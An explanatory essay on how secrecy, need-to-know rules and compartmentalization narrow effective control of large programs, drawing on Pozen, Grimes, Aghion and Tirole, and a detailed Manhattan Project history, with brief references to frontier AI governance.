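# How secrecy and need-to-know rules narrow control of powerful programs, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI

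## How secrecy changes who controls a program

Government secrecy is the withholding of official information from everyone outside a chosen group. In the United States it rests on classification, the formal marking of information as secret, with penalties for unauthorized disclosure. American officials have run very large programs this way since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Secrecy rules determine which officials, legislators, scientists and employees can change a program's course, though most arguments about secrecy concern what the public may know. The same questions now come up about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time.

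Formal control is the legal right to decide about a program. Effective control is the practical ability to change what the program does, which requires knowledge plus either a legal right or some other source of pressure. Different people often hold the two. A president may have the right to cancel a weapon but never hear of the flaw that would justify cancelling it. An engineer three levels down may have no right to decide anything, yet everyone builds what the engineer recommends because nobody else has read the test results. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes the same distinction in business. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

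### What it takes to steer a program

To steer a program, a person has to know that it exists, understand it well enough to see what should change, and have some power to make other people adjust. That power can come from authority, money, a vote in a legislature, refusing to do the work, or publicity. It is of little use to someone who doesn't know where to apply it. For example, a legislator who approves a large budget line with a dull name, unaware that it contains a secret aircraft, helps fund the aircraft without having any control over it. People tend to judge who controls something by who holds these powers, probably because they are easy to find on paper.

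Ordinary secrecy rules work almost entirely by limiting who knows that a program exists and who understands it. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with classified information up to a given level. People without one, nearly everybody, can't understand a secret program, and if its existence is also secret, they don't know about it at all. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person gets only the information that their own task requires. This excludes people whom the government has already judged trustworthy, including experts in neighboring offices who would make good critics, so it matters a lot who decides what each task requires. Compartmentalization means dividing a program so that each worker sees one part and few people see the whole. The workers know that something exists and could stop working on it, but they don't understand enough to judge whether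 they should.

These rules leave formal powers intact. Legislators can still vote and cabinet secretaries can still sign, even in special access programs, which restrict access more than ordinary clearances do.

### Four ways to lose control of a program

When most people complain about secrecy, they mean that it excludes outsiders. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) separates shallow secrets from deep ones, a distinction he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something and can roughly estimate what, and deep if a small group of similar officials hides the fact that it exists. Scheppele gives the example of a boss who holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. The employee can ask about the meeting only if she hears that it took place.

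In a government, a committee chair who has never heard of a program won't think to ask about it, so no hearing takes place and no agency has to prepare an answer. The people running the program meet no objections, but they also miss out on better ideas from outsiders, who have no reason to offer them.

Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. Timing matters because a legislature that learns of an operation after it ends can no longer stop or change it. Depth also depends on how the secret is described. During the Second World War anyone could assume that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have anticipated a nuclear one. Pozen points out that the bomb program therefore looks like a shallow secret if it is described as weapons development and a deep one if it is described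 as building a nuclear weapon.

Fragmentation can keep people inside a program from knowing enough to object to it. A machinist who makes a part without learning what it is for could hurt the program by quitting, but can't tell whether the whole deserves a protest. A colleague in the next compartment can't tell either without the machinist's half of the picture, so both keep working. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes the philosopher M Dentith's observation that a person can take part in a conspiracy without realizing it. Fragmentation also has a sound protective purpose. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners split up their plans so that any single leak would do limited damage. Unfortunately, splitting up plans this way also limits what conscientious employees can understand about their work.

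Secrecy rules can also bar senior officials from consulting others. An official who gets a secret briefing on a technical program, and may not discuss it with staff, outside scientists or a lawyer, has to judge alone from whatever the program's managers chose to present. The German sociologist Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, compared a political leader facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. He described how rulers had coped by gathering several experts into a standing council and using each one to keep the others in check. Officials who may not consult anyone have no way to check one expert's advice against another's.

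Telling a few more people about a secret plan may change what happens if they are of a different kind from those who already know. Pozen imagines the CIA's leaders and a few White House officials planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Everyone who knows has a similar background and a professional habit of concealment, and adding a few more CIA officers would probably not change the outcome. Then several Justice Department lawyers hear of the plan. Their main job is to enforce the law, which prohibits assassinating foreign leaders, so they will probably object. If they lose the argument, they may take it to other officials.

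Penalties for public dissent are aimed at objectors who have lost the argument inside a program and are thinking of going to the press. According to Pozen, First Amendment doctrine gives little protection to officials who leak and a good deal to journalists who publish. A 1950 federal statute makes it a crime to publish certain classified intelligence information, but as of 2010 prosecutors had hardly ever used it. The legal risk therefore falls mostly on the insider, and journalists usually have nothing to print until an insider accepts that risk.

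Secrecy has legitimate uses. It hides plans and weaknesses from adversaries, lets officials float bad ideas and change their minds, and protects personal data in government files. Small disclosures can also add up, because an adversary can piece together details that look harmless on their own. Sometimes there is even good reason to hide that a secret exists. An assassination plot would probably fail if the target's intelligence service got a vague warning. Disease-control officials who have found a new virus but don't yet know how dangerous it is might reasonably say nothing for a while to avoid a panic.

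Pozen accepts these points but still thinks deep secrecy usually does more harm than good. The argument from candor, for instance, supports only shallow secrets. Everyone knows that the US Supreme Court's justices confer in private, and they seem to deliberate well without hiding that they meet. More fundamentally, he objects that somebody has to judge whether the secret policy is better than the alternatives, and only the people keeping a deep secret can do that.

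### Why access lists shrink

People who guard a secret have one more reason to exclude others, because each person who knows it makes a leak more likely. If each informed person has an independent 1% chance of leaking each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 10 people, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000. The risk also grows with time, so ten people over ten years are as risky as a hundred people over one year. At this rate, keeping the ten-year risk below 10% would mean limiting the secret to one person.

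The 1% figure is an assumption that gives round results. Treating each person's decision to leak as independent is a simplification, because colleagues share grievances, talk to each other, and notice what happened to the last person who leaked.

Still, the shape of the curve explains a good deal about how guards behave. Cutting a list from 1,000 names to 900 has no measurable effect on the risk. Cutting it from 100 to 50 lowers the yearly risk from 63% to about 40%, and going from 50 to 10 lowers it to below 10%. Each name removed lowers the risk by more than the one before, so by this calculation there is always a reason to cut further. The calculation doesn't account for what the removed person would have noticed.

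Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published a model of this kind. He wanted to show that something like a faked moon landing would need too many people to stay hidden. To estimate the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, he took three scandals that did come out:

- the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance (at most 30,000 people, 6 years)
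- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years)
- bad forensic work at the FBI (500 people, 6 years)

He assumed that the odds of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal broke, and solved for the individual rate. The answers run from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in ten thousand, which is far below 1%. Putting them into the simple formula gives a much calmer picture:

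| People informed | Yearly chance of a leak at 1% each (assumed) | At Grimes's highest estimate | At Grimes's lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 22% | 0.4% |

(His own formula is slightly different. He treats 1 − (1 − p)^N, where *p* is the individual chance and *N* the number of people, as the *rate* at which exposures occur, and takes the chance of exposure within *t* years to be 1 − e^(−rate × t). That rate can't exceed one a year, so even an infinitely large group would have only a 63% chance of exposure in its first year, which is odd. For short lists the two methods nearly agree. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, also repaired the equations for groups that grow or shrink, and his results for groups of constant size stand.)

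Hagen makes two objections to these rates. First, all three scandals came to light, so the sample leaves out every secret that held, which would make the estimates too high. Second, Grimes counted whole workforces instead of only the people who knew, which makes the estimates too low. He did this knowingly, to be generous to the conspirators. If 300 people had known about PRISM instead of 30,000, the same method would give a rate a hundred times higher, and if a dozen had known, it would give 1%. So the assumed figure isn't absurd, but nobody knows the rate to within a factor of about a thousand.

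The headcount matters just as much when the model is used to predict how long a secret will last. Grimes assigned 411,000 people to the moon hoax, which was NASA's peak employment, and found a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. Hagen sees no reason why more than a few hundred would have been in a position to tell. With 300 people and the same individual rate, the model takes more than two thousand years to reach the same chance of exposure. Hagen's objection is an argument about compartmentalization, since a program can employ a great many people while only a few know enough to give it away.

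Hagen adds that a leak doesn't always expose anything. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their findings in medical journals for years. Many secrets also only have to last until the plan has been carried out.

Shortening the list could also backfire. Pozen suspects that very deep secrets breed leaks, because a troubled insider with nobody left to argue with may see full publicity as the only remedy. If so, each person becomes more likely to leak as the list gets shorter. But if each of 100 people starts with a 1% chance of leaking, cutting the list to 10 still lowers the overall risk unless each remaining person becomes nearly ten times as likely to talk. People guarding a secret who keep cutting the list are probably right about leaks most of the time, but they may be quite wrong about how the cuts affect the program.

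### Where the control goes

Secrecy can strengthen the official at the top, because fewer people are able to object to what the president or chief executive wants. Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy*, held that a secret gives its owner an exceptional position more or less regardless of its content, partly because people wrongly assume that whatever is hidden must be important. He also repeated an observation that secret intrigues at the English court began once the king had constitutional advisers, rather than under despotism. The king then gathered an unofficial circle to get around the ministers forced on him.

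Max Weber argued that secrecy can strengthen officials at the expense of the rulers they serve. He granted that diplomacy and military planning need concealment, but thought officials extend it far beyond those fields because it adds to their own power. He also thought they like a "poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament." In his view, an absolute monarch, who answers to no parliament or press, is in a way more helpless than other rulers because everything he knows comes from his own officials. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees about abolishing serfdom, for example, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. A constitutional king can often get more done because he learns things from public criticism that his experts would not tell him. But Weber noted that a monarch surrounded by ambitious candidates for promotion can replace an inconvenient official,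 and he left open whether the power of officials was growing in modern states.

Aghion and Tirole get a result similar to Weber's from a model in which everyone behaves sensibly and nobody has to be devious. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, the superior picks the project. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior accepts the subordinate's favorite, because overruling it without that information would probably make things worse. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and in those cases the subordinate has the real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal power to decide.

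Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the superior can expect a gain of

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where *B* is what the superior's own favorite project would yield and α is the share of *B* that the subordinate's favorite yields on average. Take *e* = 0.8, purely for illustration. If the superior is informed half the time, the subordinate's choice prevails 40% of the time. If access rules push *E* down to 0.05, it prevails 76% of the time. How much this hurts depends on α. When the two want exactly the same thing (α = 1), the superior's expected gain slips from 90% of *B* to 81%. When α is 0.4, it drops from 66% to about 35%.

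Aghion and Tirole wrote about organizations in general, not state secrets, and they consider some loss of control worth accepting at times, since subordinates work harder when they expect to be overruled less often. They also find that overload, urgency and having several superiors shift real authority to subordinates. A secret program can easily have all three, and secrecy adds to their effect by making it harder for superiors to learn things independently.

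Secrecy may move control from the person who formally holds it to whoever keeps the access list and decides who is read in (given formal access to a particular secret program). The list-keeper never has to overrule anyone, because choosing who is read in determines whose advice the person with formal control can hear. Or secrecy may leave nobody in control. The engineers understand only their own compartments, the legislator has a vote but no details, the chief has full authority but only a two-page summary, and the list-keeper knows who has access but not how the technology works. Together they have the knowledge and authority needed to steer the program, but no one person has enough of both.

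To find out who controlled a real program, researchers can look for a time when someone with formal control wanted a change, or would have wanted one if they had known the facts. If the change happened, the official at the top was in control. If it didn't happen because the people who could have ordered it never heard of the problem, whoever kept them off the access list may have been in control. The hardest case to spot is a program that continues after its original reason is gone, while everyone involved assumes that somebody else has considered stopping it.

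## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The Army took over the Manhattan Project from civilian scientists in June 1942, and that September it gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had been running Army construction, including the Pentagon. People arguing about AI still cite the project as proof that a government can hide an enormous program, so it matters whom Groves managed to keep out.

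President Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" in a short note to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. Refugee physicists had already proposed in 1939 that their colleagues stop publishing on uranium fission, and from June 1940 the civilian committee in charge of the research had required compartmentalization and clearances. Groves extended these rules to nearly everything else.

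### How Groves divided the work

Groves put the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the laboratory that designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Universities in Chicago, New York and Berkeley did much of the other research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Badge colors showed how much a worker could know. Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges and learned only what their own tasks required. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

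*Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes the project's written security rules. To enforce need-to-know, managers had to split employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Officials also cut up plant blueprints so that no one could infer much from a single sheet, forbade suppliers to make and assemble an item in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

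Laboratories could exchange information only under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves worked one out with Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos. It allowed the two laboratories to exchange only data that would help the work at both, and it named the people who could exchange it. It barred any exchange on several subjects, including production reactors, weapons and the schedules for parts of the work. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only if Oppenheimer or a designated group leader traveled to Chicago.

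Groves also acquired his own security service. John Lansdale, a lawyer turned Army officer, asked each of the Army's regional commands for one officer who would report directly to him, bypassing that officer's own general. When the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to the regional commands at the start of 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the project to keep control of it. The project eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, and its agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. This probably helped catch careless talkers, but it also meant that an official who thought the rules had gone too far would have had to complain to people who worked for Groves.

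### How many people knew

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 employees in June 1944, according to the project's once-secret personnel report, which Wellerstein (2013) cites in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* *The Bomb Goes Public*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's official history, rounds the peak to 130,000. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, puts it above 160,000 in late 1944 or early 1945, which is hard to reconcile with the personnel report. Turnover was so high that the peak understates how many people took part. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

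The usual figure for how many people understood the project comes from a LIFE article by Francis Sill Wickware, dated August 20, 1945. He wrote that "probably" no more than a few dozen men in the country knew its full meaning, and that "perhaps" a thousand others knew it had to do with atoms. These numbers are a journalist's guess from two weeks after Hiroshima, not a count.

Probably between several hundred and two or three thousand people knew that the goal was a bomb, or no more than about 2% of the peak workforce. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition about the bomb at the Chicago laboratory alone. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most, and many of its scientists wore white badges. A few dozen is certainly too low an estimate for those who knew the purpose, but it may be about right for those who knew how all the sites fitted together. These estimates exclude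 people who had only heard rumors. According to the History News Network, Wellerstein regards the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon as something of an "open secret" in wartime Washington.

Most of the others had no idea what their work was for. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, quotes several Oak Ridge workers from a 1947 radio program. One woman in the laundry held uniforms up to an instrument and sent them back for another wash if it clicked. She learned only after the bombing that she had been checking for radiation. A man who had watched two air intakes for two months, thinking they were smokestacks, saw no smoke, decided that something funny was going on, and announced that he was leaving. Managers couldn't give people a reason to take pride in the work, so they offered sports, including 81 softball teams. At the electromagnetic plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false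 account of what they were making.

The one real power these workers had was to quit, and they used it constantly. Monthly turnover averaged 20% in construction at Hanford and 17% in construction at Oak Ridge. The personnel report listed illness, a move, a sick relative, a better job, bad conditions, the draft, and low pay as the reasons for resigning from Hanford. None of these concerned whether the United States should build an atomic bomb. Hundreds of thousands of people left the project, and hardly any could have been passing judgment on it.

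### What reached the president

About twenty years later, Groves described his dealings with his superiors to the journalist Stephane Groueff, in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection. Groves said he met Roosevelt once and didn't know whether the president ever asked about the project, though Bush saw Roosevelt from time to time and kept him informed. He had no dealings with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, until the fall of 1944. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, never asked him for reports.

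Groves remembered sending his superiors about four written reports during the war. The first went in December 1942. He rushed to write the second in August 1943 because he had just heard that Roosevelt and Churchill were about to meet in Quebec. Marshall had an aide put it in a safe, saying he was afraid it was too late. In the eight months between the two reports, the engineers could not make a working barrier, the porous material that one of the huge uranium plants at Oak Ridge depended on. Groves saw no reason to tell Marshall that the work was going badly.

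Groves's superiors relied on the Military Policy Committee to warn them of trouble. Its members were Bush (with James Conant, the president of Harvard, as his alternate), a general and an admiral. Groves kept the minutes, which at first listed decisions the committee had reached. Later they also listed decisions Groves had made and was reporting to the committee. These gradually replaced the committee's own decisions, until it decided almost nothing in its last few meetings. This looks a lot like Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior who doesn't know enough to overrule a subordinate approves the subordinate's choices.

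Bush could have been a check on Groves, because he had his own access to the president and understood the science. But Groves recalled that Stimson and Marshall grew tired of Bush's ideas on how to run the war and politely avoided him toward the end.

Groves was an old man describing his own importance, so his account deserves some suspicion, but he was also criticizing an arrangement he had found convenient. He told Groueff that in Marshall's place he would have required reports, and that nobody in Marshall's position should have let him go "freewheeling." By April 1945 Groves was seeing Stimson all the time.

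Roosevelt, Stimson and Marshall could have learned anything they liked by asking, so need-to-know rules can't explain why they didn't. They were fighting a world war, and Marshall disliked interfering with subordinates. Secrecy probably contributed indirectly, because no newspaper, congressional hearing or rival agency ever gave them a reason to ask.

### Hiding the money from Congress

Goldberg writes that Bush, for reasons of "security and expedience," didn't want to ask Congress for the money. This was one reason the project went to the Army engineers, whose wartime budget was so large that nobody would notice the spending. In late 1941 the scientists estimated that the project would cost $133 million. By the end of 1942 Groves had committed the government to more than half a billion, and the final cost was over $2 billion, at least fifteen times the estimate.

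Groves held that members of Congress and the executive branch, like everyone else, should get access only if they needed to know, not because of their official position. The Army could follow this rule as long as it could pay for the project from money it already had. By early 1944, project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much to hide without help, so Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

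On February 18, 1944, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson reviewed the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the weapon's likely power, and Marshall described its place in the strategy for winning the war. The congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June, the Senate party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, got the same briefing along with Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges from the subcommittee on military spending, and all four promised to help and to say nothing.

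Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the 1944 authorization at $800 million, hidden in an innocuous clause from all but eight legislators. The National Counterintelligence Center names seven. The difference hardly matters in a Congress of 531 members. The monthly spending figures, which the nuclear historian Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, show how late each group arrived:

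| Date | Who was briefed or shown the project | Running total | Already spent by the start of that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1944 | Three House leaders | 3 | $430 million |
| June 1944 | Four senators | 7 | $729 million |
| May 1945 | Five members of the House Appropriations Committee | 12 | $1.54 billion |

The project had spent about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, so nearly 90% of the money was gone before anyone in Congress inspected a plant.

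It's unclear what the first seven members could have done with their knowledge. They had votes, and the leaders among them could have held up the money. But they had promised silence, so they couldn't ask their staffs to check the estimates or explain to colleagues why a large item deserved a second look. Their information came from the three men asking for the money. Most other members accepted their leaders' word that the work was secret and necessary.

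The War Department talked Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, out of visiting Oak Ridge in late 1943. In February 1945 he said that he had heard rumors of waste and insisted on seeing the sites before he approved any more money. Stimson enlisted John Taber, another member of the committee, and they persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor in return for a visit to some of the outside installations. Stimson and Groves then concluded that more members would soon ask for visits, and started planning tours.

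Engel knew less than the leaders Stimson had briefed, but he got more from the War Department because he hadn't promised to keep quiet and could embarrass it in public. Still, he and four colleagues got only a two-day visit to Oak Ridge in May 1945, guided by Groves and the district engineer. They left convinced that the government had spent the money well. No senators saw a site until after Japan's surrender.

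### What Truman knew

As a senator from Missouri, Harry Truman chaired a committee that uncovered waste in military spending. In June 1943 the committee began asking about the Army's land purchases around Hanford. Stimson phoned Truman, said the purchases were part of a very important secret development, and asked him to leave the matter alone. Truman agreed at once. He also learned more than Stimson had told him, and a month later he wrote to a friend that the plant was for a secret weapon that would produce a terrific explosion.

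Later that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The government's Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary code for the press, got the story withdrawn before it spread far. Truman tried again in March 1944, asking Stimson to let a committee staff member look into the project, but Stimson refused.

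Truman became vice president in January 1945. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the small group that set atomic policy from 1941, but nobody briefed Truman. The office evidently didn't entitle its holder to know. This made sense under Groves's rule, since a vice president doesn't need information about a bomb for any task until the president dies. Roosevelt died on April 12. Stimson briefly told Truman that evening about a new explosive of enormous power, and on April 25 Stimson and Groves gave him a proper briefing.

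For those thirteen days, the president had the highest formal authority over the project but knew less about it than a white-badge physicist at Los Alamos. No one seems to have needed a decision from him, so the delay probably did little harm, but it would have been more dangerous if Roosevelt had died in the first week of August.

### Did compartmentalization slow the work?

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and also defended it as good management. He thought it kept people focused on their own work and reminded them that they were there to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity.

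Many of the scientists thought compartmentalization was absurd. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the policy was like working with three hands tied behind your back. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had done the most to get the government interested, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He believed that the people who knew each half of the answer were in different compartments, so nobody realized in time that uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb, could be produced in quantity.

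Szilard's claim is the most specific, but it is a poor argument against Groves, because if compartmentalization did hide the answer, it did so mostly before the Army arrived, under rules that civilian scientists administered. Goldberg's history suggests other causes too. In early 1941, Bush's advisers doubted that a bomb would be ready in time to be used in the war. The committee reviewing the question paid little attention to engineering until Bush added engineers and narrowed the question. That autumn, it reported that a bomb was a virtual certainty, given enough effort.

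The milder complaints are more convincing because they came from people who had to make the system work. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more senior people from compartmentalization. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos was too strict, and Oppenheimer thought his laboratory had too few links with the others. In September 1945 James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at Chicago, conceded that the Army had been right to be unrelenting. He still said the policy had wasted talent and "precious time," though nobody has reliably estimated how much time was lost.

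Oppenheimer won one large exception to the need-to-know rules. He insisted that difficult problems needed open discussion, and held a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos where white-badge scientists heard about progress and obstacles across the whole laboratory. Scientists could talk fairly freely inside the fence, while guards, mail censors and travel rules kept them from talking to anyone outside it. In the summer of 1944, after the government had committed more than $500 million to producing plutonium, they found that the simple gun-type design wouldn't work with it. Los Alamos reorganized within two weeks to work on a different design. The colloquium probably made that easier, though having first claim on the country's people and materials must have helped too.

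Goldberg told the Library of Congress that he had first seen Groves as a bumbler obsessed with procedure, but came to think he was a genius at putting large organizations together. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Goldberg credits him with understanding that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. Most employees were building or running factories, and a colloquium would not have helped them do it faster. But Goldberg's *Big Science* also describes Groves as an ambitious officer who skipped the pilot plants and committed half a billion dollars in three months. The plutonium scare shows how badly that could have gone, and in an ordinary program Congress would have held hearings about it.

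### Where dissenting scientists could go

A scientist who objected to the project's direction could complain to the laboratory director, who could pass the complaint to Groves's staff, who could pass it to Stimson. Two eminent scientists, Conant and Tolman, advised Groves and often visited the laboratories. Groves told Groueff that when Tolman sat in on meetings at Los Alamos, the scientists *thought* they were getting right in with him. Anyone who went to the press risked prison. LIFE described the threat at Oak Ridge as ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine. A scientist who went to Congress would have had to guess which members knew about the project.

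Franck anticipated this problem when he joined the project in 1942, and got Compton to promise that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he and six colleagues at Chicago, including Szilard, wrote the Franck report, on the political consequences of using the bomb. They argued that events had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger when the rest of mankind didn't. Franck took the report to Washington and tried to see Stimson, but was told he was out of town and left it with an aide. It's unclear whether Stimson ever read it.

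Szilard preferred to go around the hierarchy. In May 1945 he tried to see Truman, and the White House sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes was unmoved. In July Szilard drafted a petition to the president and collected 70 signatures at Chicago. He also sent copies to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer objected to circulating it there, so few of the people building the bomb had a chance to sign it. Szilard gave the petition to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy on July 24, and Groves had it the next day. He kept it until August 1, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

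Secrecy rules limited the petition's possible signers to people who already knew about the bomb, made it easy for one laboratory director to keep the petition out of the other laboratory, and required Szilard to send it through the officer whose program it questioned. Groves could block it by holding it for a week, without answering its arguments. A faster route might not have changed Truman's mind, though, and a wartime president might well have ignored 70 physicists who wrote to him openly.

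### Better hidden from Congress than from Moscow

The project's security staff found no German espionage against it during the war, but they found plenty of Soviet espionage. In early 1943 they learned that Communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. A year later the FBI discovered that a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from employees at Chicago. In both cases the laboratory dismissed the suspects. The security staff did not learn of the most serious spying, at Los Alamos, until late summer 1945, after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, had worked on the plutonium bomb and passed a great deal of information about it to the Soviets by June 1945. Investigators took years to find out about him. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, also supplied information.

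In June 1945, the Soviet government almost certainly knew more about the design of the bomb than any member of Congress, mainly because need-to-know rules restrict only people who follow them. Engel had to ask the War Department for a visit, which it could refuse, while the Soviets needed just one person inside the project who was willing to talk.

The worst leak came from the laboratory with the colloquium, as Groves could fairly have pointed out. But Fuchs needed to know much of what he gave away because he worked on the plutonium bomb, so stricter compartments would have kept only part of it secret. Compartments probably did limit what the spies at Berkeley and Chicago could pass on. How much the Soviets gained overall is uncertain. Their main shortage was uranium ore, and some historians think they spent as much time checking the stolen information as it saved them.

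In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign of secret research and wrote to Stalin about it.

Groves also relaxed his rules when he needed someone. In 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project." He later explained that speed came first in security decisions. He was probably right about Oppenheimer. But he also judged Congress by whether he needed it, so he kept it out until the money ran short.

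### What secrecy changed

The Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project*, calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let project leaders make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. The history also suggests that White House support contributed to this freedom, since Groves knew he would have money as long as he had that support. With that backing during a world war, Groves could have done much of what he did without hiding the project from Congress.

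The B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb, according to Wellerstein's overview for the Veterans Breakfast Club, and Congress funded it knowing what it was. All seven legislators whom Stimson briefed supported the atomic project, as did the five who toured Oak Ridge. So Congress would probably have funded the bomb if all its members had known about it. Stimson and Roosevelt gave Groves priority over other war programs, and he skipped the pilot plants because he was in a hurry.

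Secrecy seems to have weakened scrutiny of the project's spending. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, its chairman, David Lilienthal, couldn't justify his first budget request because the Army had left no books showing what anything cost. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that a congressman was still complaining about the commission's lax estimates three years later. Other wartime programs had to account to Congress for their costs, so war alone doesn't explain the weak scrutiny. Secrecy also kept Truman ignorant of the project while he was vice president, and kept nearly all the workers from forming an opinion about what they were making.

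Of secrecy's effects, the hardest to judge is whether it kept people from reconsidering the project once its original purpose had gone. The Americans started it because they feared a German bomb. Goldberg writes that the Germans decided against an all-out effort at about the same time as the Americans decided to make one, and that by Germany's surrender in May 1945, it had been clear for six months that there would be no German bomb. Work sped up anyway. The war with Japan continued and Groves wanted to end it, so the project might well have gone on even under full public scrutiny. But very few people knew both that the United States was building a bomb and that Germany wasn't. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is supposedly the only one who left Los Alamos on ethical grounds, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that even his story is more complicated than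 the usual account.

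## Classification law and special access programs since 1946

Congress made many of Groves's wartime secrecy rules permanent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb program from the Army the following January. The act also gave the commission a secrecy rule that was in one way stricter than any Groves had used.

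### Secret from the moment of creation

The act created a category called restricted data, which included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium for them, and using those materials to generate power. Data left the category only if the commission decided that publishing it would not harm the country's defense. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

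Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, even if a physicist with no clearance works it out alone. Under most other secrecy rules, an official must first decide that the information is dangerous, and other people can later question that decision. In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

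Congress rewrote the act in 1954, mainly to allow private nuclear power, and kept the rule. The White House's *Access to Classified Information*, an executive order on clearances, still lists the 1954 act as a basis for secrecy separate from presidential orders.

In 1944 seven members of Congress had learned about the bomb because Roosevelt and Stimson chose to tell them. In 1946 Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and gave those eighteen members a legal right to information by requiring the commission to keep them "fully and currently informed."

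In May 1947 Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told members of the new committee about a secret agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill had made at Quebec in 1943. Each leader had promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Congress had just passed a law that cut off nearly all exchange of nuclear information with Britain, and the members who drafted it hadn't known about the agreement. Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the act, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement.

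### Classification by executive order

Nearly all other American classification rests on executive orders, which a president can rewrite without asking Congress. Roosevelt issued the first one in 1940, and Truman extended the system to civilian agencies in 1951. Barack Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, in 2009. Presidents can quickly apply this power to new subjects, as the White House did in June 2026 when it ordered agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models.

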